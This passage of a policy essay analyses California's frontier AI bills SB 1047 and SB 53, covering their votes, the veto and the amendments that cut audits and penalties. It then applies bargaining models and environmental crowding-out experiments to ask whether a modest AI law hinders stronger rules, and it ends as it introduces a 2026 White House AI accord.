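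The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, and the legislature did not attempt an override.

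The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on the night of 12 September 2025, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's version the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed an earlier Assembly count of 45 to 7, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. The Senate had passed the bill by 37 to 0 in May, but that vote shows little about support for the frontier rules, because Wiener did not add the transparency act until July.

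SB 53, the weaker bill, received 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 and one fewer in the final Senate vote. Both bills comfortably exceeded the 41 votes needed in the Assembly and the 21 needed in the Senate. Only SB 53 became law because the governor signed it and vetoed SB 1047.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to SB 1047 regulating models by their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the ones it covered. For example, a small model built to design pathogens could be a greater threat than a very large one that answers customers' questions, but the bill would have regulated only the large one.

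He also complained that SB 1047 did not consider whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Finally, he wanted rules that were based on evidence about where AI was going and could keep pace with it.

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He wanted severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. His criticism of the bill did not single out the audits, the shutdown requirement or the penalties.

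SB 53 addresses few of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It kept the computing threshold, and its revenue test makes a small company with a dangerous specialized model even less likely to face the main duties. It still does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses, and it is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The one clear improvement by Newsom's standards was that SB 53 drew on an expert report.

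A charitable reading of Newsom's position is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. Making a company publish a safety plan for a model that turns out to be harmless wastes some time, but exposing the company to damages or keeping the model off the market does much more harm. A less charitable reading is that the threshold was a pretext and Newsom simply wanted lighter rules. On either reading, a better definition of frontier models would probably not have been enough to get SB 1047's duties past him.

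### What the governor's experts recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and did not endorse a bill, so both sides could quote it.

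The working group's main recommendation was transparency about the risks of AI models, what developers do to reduce them and how they justify their decisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the group's comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The group also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers, not just crimes, because a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

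The working group did not think transparency was enough by itself. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify", and the committee noted that the group had emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety protocols. When a company publishes an account of its own tests, outsiders can check it, but publication doesn't ensure that anyone will.

The report was more flexible than either of Wiener's bills about how to set the threshold for regulation, the question that had decided the veto. It argued that no single threshold could suit every purpose. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a threshold of 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other measures, such as a model's tested capabilities or its number of users. It called for a way to replace whatever measure a legislature chose, as well as a way to update the number. It also cautioned against thresholds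 based on company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models.

### The cuts to SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out some of the report's recommendations, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The July bill was already much weaker than SB 1047, with no general duty to prevent harm and no ban on risky releases. Over the next two months it lost several more provisions.

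The biggest loss was the audit requirement. Earlier versions of SB 53, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent the Attorney General a summary. Under SB 1047, audits would have started four years earlier and checked compliance with the statute, including its duty of reasonable care. SB 53's audit requirement was therefore already much weaker than SB 1047's before it was cut.

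The sequence of texts suggests that the clause was removed in the amendments of 2 September. Four days earlier, the Assembly's appropriations committee, which considers what bills will cost, had voted 11 to 1 to pass the bill with changes. A broader rewrite followed on 5 September.

Other cuts reduced the number of companies and models covered. Legislators raised the revenue threshold and excluded models below the computing threshold, whereas the July version had still required a large developer's protocol to address its foundation models in general. That exclusion created part of the gap described earlier for efficiently trained models.

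Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced the Attorney General's power to update the definitions. The department may suggest measuring capability instead of computing power, which is the kind of flexibility the working group wanted. But an advisory report is a weaker safeguard than a power to make rules, particularly if companies have meanwhile become used to being exempt.

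Several amendments narrowed what companies must disclose and what happens if they break the rules:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm, which is why a developer can now keep a harmless-looking theft of weights to itself.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, including outside specialists who attack models to find weaknesses.
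- Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
- A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk does not break the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Making the internal assessments confidential matters a great deal to people who fear a secret intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. The state will still receive some information, but independent researchers will not be able to examine it.

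The final bill also stopped cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban applies retroactively to local rules adopted since 1 January 2025. San Francisco, for example, could not require the AI companies based there to undergo audits of these risks. This is the only part of SB 53 that prohibits stronger rules, although the state legislature can still pass them.

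Some of the cuts departed from the working group's advice. Lawmakers removed the audits, though the group had emphasized independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold after the group had warned against thresholds based on company size. SB 53 follows the group's report most closely on public safety frameworks and incident reporting, which require the least of companies already doing something similar.

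### Supporters and opponents

Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Labor federations, the University of California, children's advocates and many AI safety groups supported SB 53. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, registered its support even though its leading forecasters wanted audits.

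Anthropic supported the bill too. In its letter to the committee, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047. It also pointed out that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and other leading companies already followed. Without such a law, it argued, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

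The Secure AI Project made a similar point when it called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. That was a good way to reassure legislators about cost. It also means the law's immediate benefit was mostly to prevent companies from backsliding. To make them safer than they already were, SB 53 would have to work indirectly, through public pressure or later legislation.

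Industry groups including CalChamber, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed SB 1047, and many of them still objected to SB 53 after the cuts. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the latest changes.

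The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would waste effort planning for speculative harms. It also thought that published safety reports could reveal business strategies or point attackers to weaknesses. In its letter, the group objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the final SB 53.

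CalChamber and its two allies objected to more specific provisions. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the revenue test, quoting the working group's warning about company size and citing DeepSeek as a smaller developer with powerful models. Their criticism of the test was reasonable, but if Wiener had dropped it, the bill would have covered more companies and probably made more opponents.

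The three groups softened their tone somewhat after the amendments, thanking Wiener and saying he had made meaningful progress. But they still did not support the bill, even though the amendments had removed the audits and cut the penalty to a tenth of the original. If the cuts were meant to end the industry's opposition, they largely failed.

### Could Newsom have signed a bill with audits?

SB 53 cannot have displaced SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than three months before Wiener introduced SB 53. Newsom had no weaker frontier bill to sign instead, so by vetoing SB 1047 he chose to have no frontier law.

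The prospect of a milder law might still have influenced Newsom. In his veto message he promised to work with the legislature on another approach, and a governor who expects a milder bill next year gives up less by rejecting a strict one now. If so, the expectation of a weak law helped crowd out a stronger one before the weak law existed. The evidence for this is thin, however, because Newsom's promise was vague and he might have vetoed SB 1047 even if he had expected no later bill.

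The July 2025 version of SB 53, which would have required audits starting in 2030, is a more realistic candidate for a stronger law. Newsom never had to decide on that version, so we can only infer whether it would have become law.

There are good reasons to think Newsom might have signed a bill that required audits. He had not complained about audits in his veto message, and his own experts had emphasized independent evaluation. The proposed requirement was mild, since auditors would have checked companies against their own promises, and it would not have taken effect for more than four years, after Newsom had left office. In 2026 he signed the bills on auditor standards and voluntary assessment described earlier, which suggests that he did not object in principle to outside checks. But AI had advanced a great deal by then, and companies can accept voluntary assessment much more easily than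 compulsory audits.

The votes also suggest that audits were politically possible. The Assembly's privacy committee passed SB 53 by 10 to 0 in July, with the audit clause still in it. SB 1047's audits were tougher and would have started earlier, and that bill won 48 votes in the full Assembly. SB 53 could have lost 18 of its 59 votes there and still passed. If Wiener dropped the audits to win floor votes, he conceded more than he needed to.

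That surplus of votes is also the best evidence of another obstacle. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills after it passed both houses, so Wiener had good reason to find out what the governor would accept. If he removed a popular and fairly weak provision when he didn't need more votes, he may have believed that it made a veto more likely. Newsom's public case for the law fits this explanation. His office presented SB 53 as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he also offered it as a blueprint for other states. Compulsory audits, which the trade groups would have fought, might have made it harder to claim that the law balanced public safety with industry growth.

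But other explanations fit the same facts. The appropriations committee may have insisted on the change before it would let the bill through. Wiener may also have hoped to neutralize the trade groups or win AI companies' support. The committee's analysis attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns, and none of them to the governor.

On balance, a bill with the July audit clause had a fair chance of becoming law in 2025, while one with SB 1047's duty of care and release ban had very little. This makes California weak evidence that minimal rules crowd out stronger ones. Its legislators settled for less than they might have obtained, but they did so while negotiating the first law, before opponents could point to a weaker one already in force.

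How much California gave up by dropping the audit clause also depends on what it does next. The July version of SB 53 would have required the first audits in 2030. If the state adopts an audit requirement that takes effect by then, dropping the clause will not have delayed audits. SB 1047 would have started them in January 2026, and its veto caused the delay between those dates.

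## How a modest law changes what can pass next: a bargaining model

Once a modest law is in force, a governor gives up less by vetoing a stricter bill. A model from political economy can be used to work out how much this matters.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on school budgets. In several American states, an official such as a school superintendent proposed a budget, and residents voted yes or no. If they voted no, spending went to a fallback level that the law had set in advance. Voters could not amend the proposal, so they compared it only with the fallback. They would accept a budget well above the one they liked best if the fallback was zero, but could reject such a budget without losing much if the fallback was reasonably generous.

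Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its finances in 1916. They expected districts that could raise more without a vote to spend less, because voters there would lose less by rejecting a proposed budget.

In the AI version, a bill's sponsor replaces the superintendent, the governor replaces the voters, and the law already in force is the fallback. The same reasoning applies to any other pivotal actor, such as the legislator whose vote decides whether a veto is overridden.

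### The limit on the next law

Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10, the strictest rules anyone proposes. The sponsor wants 10. The governor prefers a level *g* and signs a bill only if it is at least as close to *g*, in either direction, as the current law, *q*.

Suppose the governor's preferred strictness, *g*, is 4 and no law is in force, so the status quo, *q*, is 0. The governor will sign a bill at 8, because 4 points too strict is no worse to them than 4 points too lenient. They will veto a bill at 9, which is 5 points too strict and so worse to them than no law. In this model, SB 1047 was too strict for the governor to sign. Whenever *q* is below *g*, the strictest bill the governor will sign is at 2*g* − *q*.

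Suppose the legislature has already passed a law at 3. That law is only 1 point short of what the governor wants, so the limit falls to 5. The governor would have signed a bill at 7 if no law had been in force, but now vetoes it, even though their opinion of the bill has not changed.

Each point of strictness in the first law lowers the limit on the later law by one point, until the first law reaches *g*. A first law at 1 leaves the limit at 7, while one at 4 gives the governor exactly what they want, so they will sign nothing stricter. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can place SB 53 precisely on this scale, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

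The model also gives a reason to put an expiry date in a modest law. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering a bill that would require federal programs to be reapproved at least every five years, starting from a budget of zero. They warned that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain, because legislators would approve a large budget rather than let an important program lapse. Supporters of strict AI rules could use the same effect. If a law at 3 expired, the fallback would return to 0 and the limit to 8. But if the legislature and governor then failed to agree, the state would have no law.

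### When the governor's preferences change

A first law might make the governor want more regulation, for instance if companies' reports revealed serious problems. If it raises the governor's preferred level by *f*, the later limit is 2(4 + *f*) − 3, or 5 + 2*f*. This exceeds the original limit of 8 only if *f* is more than 1.5, which is half the strictness the law added. Even if the first law moved the governor's preferred level from 4 to 5, the limit would be only 7.

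An outside event, such as a serious accident, can change the governor's mind whether or not the state has a law. The table gives the strictest law the governor would sign at each preferred level, up to the top of the scale.

| Governor's preferred level | With no earlier law | With a law at 3 in force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |

At 7 the formula gives 14 with no earlier law and 11 with one. Both are beyond the end of the scale, so the crowding out disappears. If a smaller shock moved the governor only from 4 to 5, the modest law would still lower what the sponsor can pass by 3 points. Bargaining therefore gives people little reason to fear a modest law now if they expect strong AI rules to pass only after a disaster, and more reason if they hope to win them in ordinary times.

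### Taking the modest law or holding out

A sponsor has to choose between a modest law and holding out when something keeps this year's bill at 3, such as a committee that will not pass more. Suppose the sponsor can accept that law now and raise it to 5 in the next period, or refuse it and have a probability *p* of passing a law at 8 in that period, and otherwise get no law.

Each point of strictness counts as one unit of benefit per period, and *w* is the weight the sponsor gives the second period relative to the first. Accepting the law is then worth 3 + 5*w* to the sponsor, and holding out is worth 8*pw*.

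If *p* is 0.625 or less, holding out is never the better choice, however heavily the sponsor weights the future. A 62.5 per cent chance of 8 is worth 5, and the sponsor could get 5 without holding out, plus 3 in the meantime. At *p* = 0.9, holding out is better if *w* is more than about 1.36, while at *p* = 0.7, *w* has to exceed 5.

This comparison somewhat favors the modest law because it treats the later step from 3 to 5 as certain. If that step also succeeds only with probability *p*, and the law otherwise stays at 3, holding out is the better choice when *w* is more than 1/(2*p* − 1). At *p* = 0.9, the required weight falls slightly, to 1.25. At *p* = 0.6, holding out could never be better before, but now it is if *w* is above 5.

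Someone who expects far more dangerous AI soon will set *w* high, because most of the harm a law could prevent lies in the second period, and today's rules matter mainly through their effect on later ones. If they think the second period holds ten times the danger, they might set *w* at 10, and under the original comparison they should hold out if *p* is above about 66 per cent. Someone who expects AI to change slowly might set *w* at 1 and should never hold out, even if they agree completely with the first person about California politics.

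Short timelines can also be a reason to accept the modest law. If the danger arrives before the next chance to legislate, a sponsor who held out for a stronger law will face it with none. *w* is high only for someone who expects the worst of the danger to come after that chance.

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2016) analyzes a two-period version of the Romer and Rosenthal model in which elections can replace both the proposer and the veto holder. In this model, proposers who care more about the future push less hard at first. But if the same veto holder is certain to stay, a proposer who wants more reform should never stop short of the level the veto holder prefers. For example, if the governor prefers 4, passing a law at 3 and raising it to 5 later is worse for the sponsor than passing a law at 5 immediately. Stopping below the current governor's preferred level makes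 sense if the sponsor expects the next governor to want stricter rules.

Their analysis also suggests that a strict law may not last. Suppose opponents of regulation win control of the legislature while the governor still prefers 4. They could repeal a law at 8, because the governor likes having no law just as much. They could cut a law at 5 only to 3, and they could not weaken a law at 3. The two-period comparison leaves out this risk, so if control of the legislature is likely to change, it overstates what a sponsor gains by holding out for 8.

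### A governor who helps write the bill

The formula assumes that the sponsor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the governor can dictate the text instead, the new law lands at 4 whether the state starts with no law or with a law at 3. The modest law then doesn't weaken the later one, because the sponsor could not have obtained 8 even without it. Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar contrast for school budgets. If rival proposals compete, voters get the budget the middle voter prefers, and the fallback should make no difference.

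Governors often have considerable influence over a bill's text, as Hochul did in New York. The more influence they have, the less a modest law can hold back a later one in this way.

### A sponsor who has to guess

Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that the proposer knew what the voters wanted. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, dropped this assumption and let the proposer try again after each rejection. A veto holder may then reject a bill she likes, hoping that the next will suit her better. In one possible outcome, the proposer starts with a demanding bill and compromises quickly, and the veto holder ends up with roughly what she wanted. SB 1047 followed by SB 53 looks a lot like this, although one veto and one compromise are weak evidence.

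They also found an outcome that is much better for the sponsor, in which the sponsor begins with a weak bill. Suppose the governor prefers either 4 or 6 and the sponsor does not know which. A bill at 8 would pass either way. The sponsor could instead offer a bill slightly below 2. A governor who prefers 4 would sign it, because a veto would be followed by a bill at 10, which they like less than no law. A governor who prefers 6 would veto it and wait for the bill at 10, which is slightly closer to what they want. The sponsor would learn from the veto which governor they are facing, and would then have no reason to offer less than 10. This gamble is better for the sponsor than a certain 8 only if the governor is more than 75 per cent likely to prefer 6.

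In Ali and colleagues' model, bargaining ends when the veto holder accepts a bill, so the model does not cover later attempts to strengthen the law. But it suggests another reason a weak law might not be followed by a strong one, which is that the governor who signed it may never have been willing to sign a much stronger bill. In that case, the weak law resulted from the governor's resistance to stronger rules and did not cause it.

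### Officials who look ahead

The governor in the basic model compares a bill only with today's law. Suppose instead that a governor who prefers 4 looks ahead and expects a successor who prefers 6, with the same sponsor still in place. If the current governor signs nothing, the successor will sign a law at 10. The law would then be 4 points from the current governor's preferred level now and 6 points away later. A law at 9 would be 5 points away in each period. Both options total 10 points if the periods count equally, so the governor would sign the law at 9, and the highest law they would accept rises from 8 to 9. Buisseret and Bernhardt found that foresighted veto holders may accept a law they like less than the current one to avoid a worse one later.

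Opponents of strict rules can also look ahead. If they control the legislature now but expect to lose it, and expect a governor who prefers 6, they could pass a law at 5 themselves. The later limit would then be 7 instead of 10.

Buisseret and Bernhardt find this kind of calculation in the history of Britain's House of Lords, whose members had mostly inherited their seats. In 1958 a Conservative government let people without inherited titles join. The Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell objected that the change made the chamber look more respectable without changing its powers, and a Conservative member of parliament later wrote that such reforms had protected the Lords from abolition. In 1969 left-wing Labour members who wanted abolition helped defeat their own government's plan for partial reform. These examples show that politicians sometimes reason this way, but they don't show how often that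 reasoning is right.

An industry group's support for a modest AI law doesn't show whether the group hopes to prevent a stricter law, wants the modest one for its own sake, or is willing to accept stricter rules later.

### More than one kind of strictness

The results depend heavily on putting every law on one scale. If preferences are fixed and people like a law less the farther it is from their favorite, nobody who prefers no law to a strict one will prefer the strict law to a modest one. A modest law can therefore reduce support for a strict one or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, similarly argues in a discussion of slippery slopes that passing a small measure will not make an unpopular larger one pass if voters are fully rational and have preferences like these.

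Some people, however, oppose a law but want it strictly enforced if it passes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) gives the example of people who would prefer marijuana to be legal but don't want a ban to go unenforced. An official might likewise oppose making AI companies publish safety frameworks, yet think that frameworks nobody checks are worse than none. Once a disclosure law passes, that official has a reason to support audits. If enough officials think this way, a modest law would make a stricter one easier to pass.

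AI law also covers several subjects, and a first law may change the fallback on only some of them. SB 53 requires frameworks but not audits, so the alternative to a later audit bill is still no audits. The first law lowers the limit on what audit rules can pass only if the governor sees audits as more of the same regulation. A governor who feels that the state has already dealt with "AI safety" will probably resist an audit bill more than one who considers audits on their own merits.

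Parties negotiating over several issues may also deliberately leave part of one unsettled. Acharya and Ortner (2013), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, modeled two parties who can divide one good now and another only later. If each party cares more about a different good and both are patient enough, they may divide only part of the first now and settle the rest together with the second. A disclosure law could be such a partial agreement if negotiators leave audits out to trade later for something else, such as federal preemption. A sponsor can make that trade only if it still has something the other side wants.

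### Who gains from the first step

After the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, economists argued about whether countries should move to a market economy all at once or in stages. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) found that gradual reforms can be easier to start when people are unsure of the results. It recommended ordering reforms so that early ones create constituencies for later ones.

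For AI, this means choosing a first law partly for the supporters it will create. California's registry of AI auditors is a plausible example, because registered firms would get more business if audits became compulsory. A disclosure law may create less organized support, since researchers and members of the public each gain only a little from better information and so have less reason to organize.

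In *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, Roland also set out the case for moving quickly. Sweeping reform takes advantage of moments when political resistance is unusually low, and it can constrain a later government. In the bargaining model, such a moment comes when a shock raises the governor's preferred level to 7. If legislators use that moment to pass a modest law, the governor's preferred level may fall again before they try for a stronger one.

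Gradual reform can stall because the people who gain from early steps may not want the later ones. Hellman (1998) argued in *Winners Take All* that this had happened in many post-communist countries. Some governments freed foreign trade before domestic prices, so managers of state companies could buy subsidized oil and gas and sell it abroad at world prices. The managers did not want to return to communism, but completing the reforms would have ended these profits, so they tried to stop the reforms halfway.

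Hellman grouped the countries by how far they had reformed. By 1994, output averaged 83 per cent of its 1989 level in the most advanced reformers, 65 and 57 per cent in the two middle groups, and 72 per cent in the slowest reformers. Inequality had also risen most in the middle groups. This is what he would expect if partial reform enriched a few people at everyone else's expense, but he cautioned that the evidence could not support causal claims. Powerful insiders might already have controlled the countries that chose partial reform.

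The main rival theory was that voters hurt by reform would turn against it. Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, compared the two theories using data from 25 post-communist countries and found that high unemployment did not threaten reform programs. This finding is evidence against the rival theory, though it does not show directly that early winners blocked further reform.

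Hellman's argument applies to AI only if a modest law gives companies something valuable that a stricter law would take away. The cost of stricter rules isn't enough, since trade groups opposed SB 1047 for that reason before California had any frontier law. SB 53 may have given companies a few things to defend, including protection from stricter city and county rules and the chance to present legal compliance as proof of safety, which an audit could weaken. These benefits are much smaller than the profits from reselling subsidized oil, so I expect a weaker effect than Hellman described.

 

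Companies that supported SB 53 are a better test of Hellman's argument than groups that fought both California bills. Those groups never wanted the first step, so their opposition to a stronger law would be little evidence either way. If the companies that supported SB 53 oppose compulsory audits and defend the existing law as sufficient, they will be behaving like Hellman's early winners. They would also have an advantage over the audit firms that Dewatripont and Roland's approach would depend on, because the large developers are few, rich and already well organized.

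## Whether a modest measure reduces demand for a strong one

In the bargaining model, the governor's preferences are fixed, but real governors respond to what voters, campaigners and other officials demand. If a modest measure satisfies those people, the governor will feel less pressure to sign a strict bill. The best evidence on this comes from environmental policy, where researchers have described a milder measure to people and then asked whether they want a strict rule.

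### Experiments on voluntary programs

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict regulation by restraining themselves a little. They ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials, because these groups often demand environmental rules. In each group, hearing about fairly modest voluntary programs reduced support for strict regulation.

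The study's supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), describes the activists. The Audubon Society, which works to protect birds, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts, and 2,374 people completed the survey in late 2013. The researchers also co-sponsored an online petition about climate change and later emailed 10,710 of its signers, of whom 16 per cent clicked through. One would expect activists like these to be the hardest people to satisfy with a modest measure.

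The survey covered six issues. On each, respondents read one argument for a strict government rule and one against it, then said whether they wanted the rule. They then answered again, supposing that companies had voluntarily taken a milder step, either shallow or deep.

| Strict rule | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drinks | At least 30 per cent recycled content | At least 70 per cent |
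| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20 per cent of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40 per cent |
| Require 60 miles per gallon from all new cars by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides, which may harm bees | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to farmers whose crops attract bees |
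| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | 25 per cent fewer bird deaths | 60 per cent fewer |

Some of the shallow steps required little change. The researchers chose 40 miles per gallon, for example, because it was close to what federal standards already required. The survey also varied whether every company in the industry took the step or only half did.

The number of companies that acted mattered more than how far each one went. In Malhotra's (2019) summary of simulations based on the results, supporters of strict regulation won in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4 per cent when every company took a deep step and to 16 per cent when every company took a shallow one. Shallow steps therefore produced about four fifths of the reduction that deep steps did (52 of 64 percentage points). When only half the companies took part, the supporters' success rate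 barely fell from 68 per cent.

These percentages describe who wins, so they can exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Suppose 101 randomly chosen members of the public decide by majority vote. If public support for a strict rule falls from about 52 to 45 per cent, the chance that they vote for it falls from 68 to 16 per cent. The chance falls this much because the public is closely divided. If 80 per cent of people wanted the rule, a 7-point fall in support would make almost no difference to the outcome.

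It is less clear how complete participation has to be. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz reported in a 2017 working paper that voluntary programs reduced support for regulation only when nearly all companies joined. In the published version, they more cautiously describe the effect as strongest when all companies joined. The experiment compared participation by all companies with participation by half, so it can't show what happens when, say, three quarters join.

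The design may also have made participation look more important than it is. The questionnaire appears to have shown each respondent both levels of participation but only one level of depth. People could see that half was less than all, but they had nothing to compare 30 per cent recycled content with. Voters often have the same difficulty in politics, though. Most can understand that every AI company has promised something, but few can judge whether the promise is demanding.

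A bigger weakness is that the survey described a hypothetical scenario in which companies kept their promises, so respondents did not have to wonder whether anyone would check. They also heard about the voluntary step just before answering, whereas voters may never hear about a real one.

### Does it happen with policies as well as promises?

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) examined a case closer to SB 53, because the mild measure was itself a policy, a green energy default that enrolls households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants supported a carbon tax less when the default was also available.

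The researchers thought the default gave people false hope that a serious problem could be solved at little cost. In support of this, they found that the effect disappeared when they told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This information did not reduce support for the default. If AI rules work the same way, supporters of a disclosure law could reduce the loss of support for stronger rules by being frank about the law's limits, though a governor who wants credit for the law may find that difficult.

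People's own actions can also reduce their support for a stronger policy. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when households had been saving electricity. People randomly chosen to report what they had done to save energy were less likely to support a higher carbon tax, and the effect was larger among those who had done more.

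But the result doesn't always appear. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that focusing people on their own sustainable behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. One possible reason is that people who notice themselves acting on a problem conclude that they care about it. Both effects could easily occur together, since some people may feel they have done their part while others feel more committed.

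This second possibility seems less relevant to AI laws. A Californian does nothing personally when a developer publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring this is unlikely to change how she sees herself. Such a law could still make the issue seem more legitimate, especially to people who had dismissed catastrophic risk as science fiction, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Self-regulation as a way to forestall law

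If modest voluntary steps reduce demand for regulation, companies have a reason to take them before the government acts. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models this as a waiting game among a company, activists who can organize a boycott, and sometimes a regulator.

Without a regulator, the company restrains itself only to prevent or end a boycott. The option to self-regulate then helps the activists and hurts the company, which would be better off if nobody expected it to change. Egorov and Harstad show that a regulator reverses these results. The company now regulates itself to avoid public regulation, so the option helps the company and hurts the activists. Activists still boycott, but to make public regulation more likely.

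As a simplified example, suppose a mandatory rule would do 10 units of good and cost the regulator 4 units to write and enforce. The company can prevent the rule by voluntarily doing slightly more than 6 units of good, because the rule would then add less than it costs. If the company does 8 units, the rule would add only 2, so the regulator leaves the company alone. If the company does only 5, the rule would add 5, so the regulator goes ahead.

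Whether the company makes this offer depends on how likely it thinks the rule is. If self-regulation costs it 3 and the rule would cost it 9, the company should self-regulate only when it puts the chance of the rule above one third, because below that, taking the risk is cheaper on average.

The possibility of self-regulation also causes delay. A regulator who expects the company to act may hold off to save the cost of a rule, while the company holds off hoping it will never have to act. Egorov and Harstad weigh this delay against the administrative costs saved. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, likewise accept that crowding out government regulation can sometimes be beneficial, but only if the company's effort is genuine. Even then, it is perhaps less beneficial than the regulation would have been.

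In the example, the regulator knows exactly how much good the company is doing. The experiments suggest that the public doesn't, or at least that it gives a shallow program nearly as much credit as a deep one. If officials follow public opinion, companies could prevent a strict rule by doing 2 units of good that voters mistake for 7. People who want strict AI rules have the most reason to worry about this case, because they would lose the stronger rule and get very little in return.

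The model also makes history harder to interpret. Companies volunteer when they feel threatened, so voluntary programs tend to appear when strict laws are most likely. Strict laws could therefore often follow voluntary programs even if the programs prevented some laws and delayed the rest. Someone who counted cases might mistakenly conclude that the programs lead to laws.

### Applying this to a law like SB 53

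Most of these studies concern voluntary action, but SB 53 is compulsory for the companies it covers, which could make it more reassuring than a voluntary measure. Every covered developer has to take part, and voters may assume that a law does more than a promise. Officials can also say that the government has already acted.

Voluntary programs appeal to people partly because they avoid government regulation. In the scenarios where every company took part, Malhotra and colleagues reminded respondents that the companies were acting "without being required by the government". Some people may have dropped their support for a ban because they dislike mandates and saw a way to avoid one. That reason is much weaker once a mandate exists, since an audit requirement would only add to the existing mandate. Hagmann and colleagues' results are a better guide to that case, and they still point toward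 crowding out.

The size of the effect depends on who knows about the law. Every respondent in the experiments had just read about the milder measure. SB 53 is a technical state statute, and it cannot reduce demand for stronger rules among voters who have never heard of it. Legislators, their staff and campaign groups do know about it, so any reduction would probably be mainly among them, which makes the results for officials more relevant than those for voters.

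### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The closest AI equivalent to these voluntary environmental programs is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

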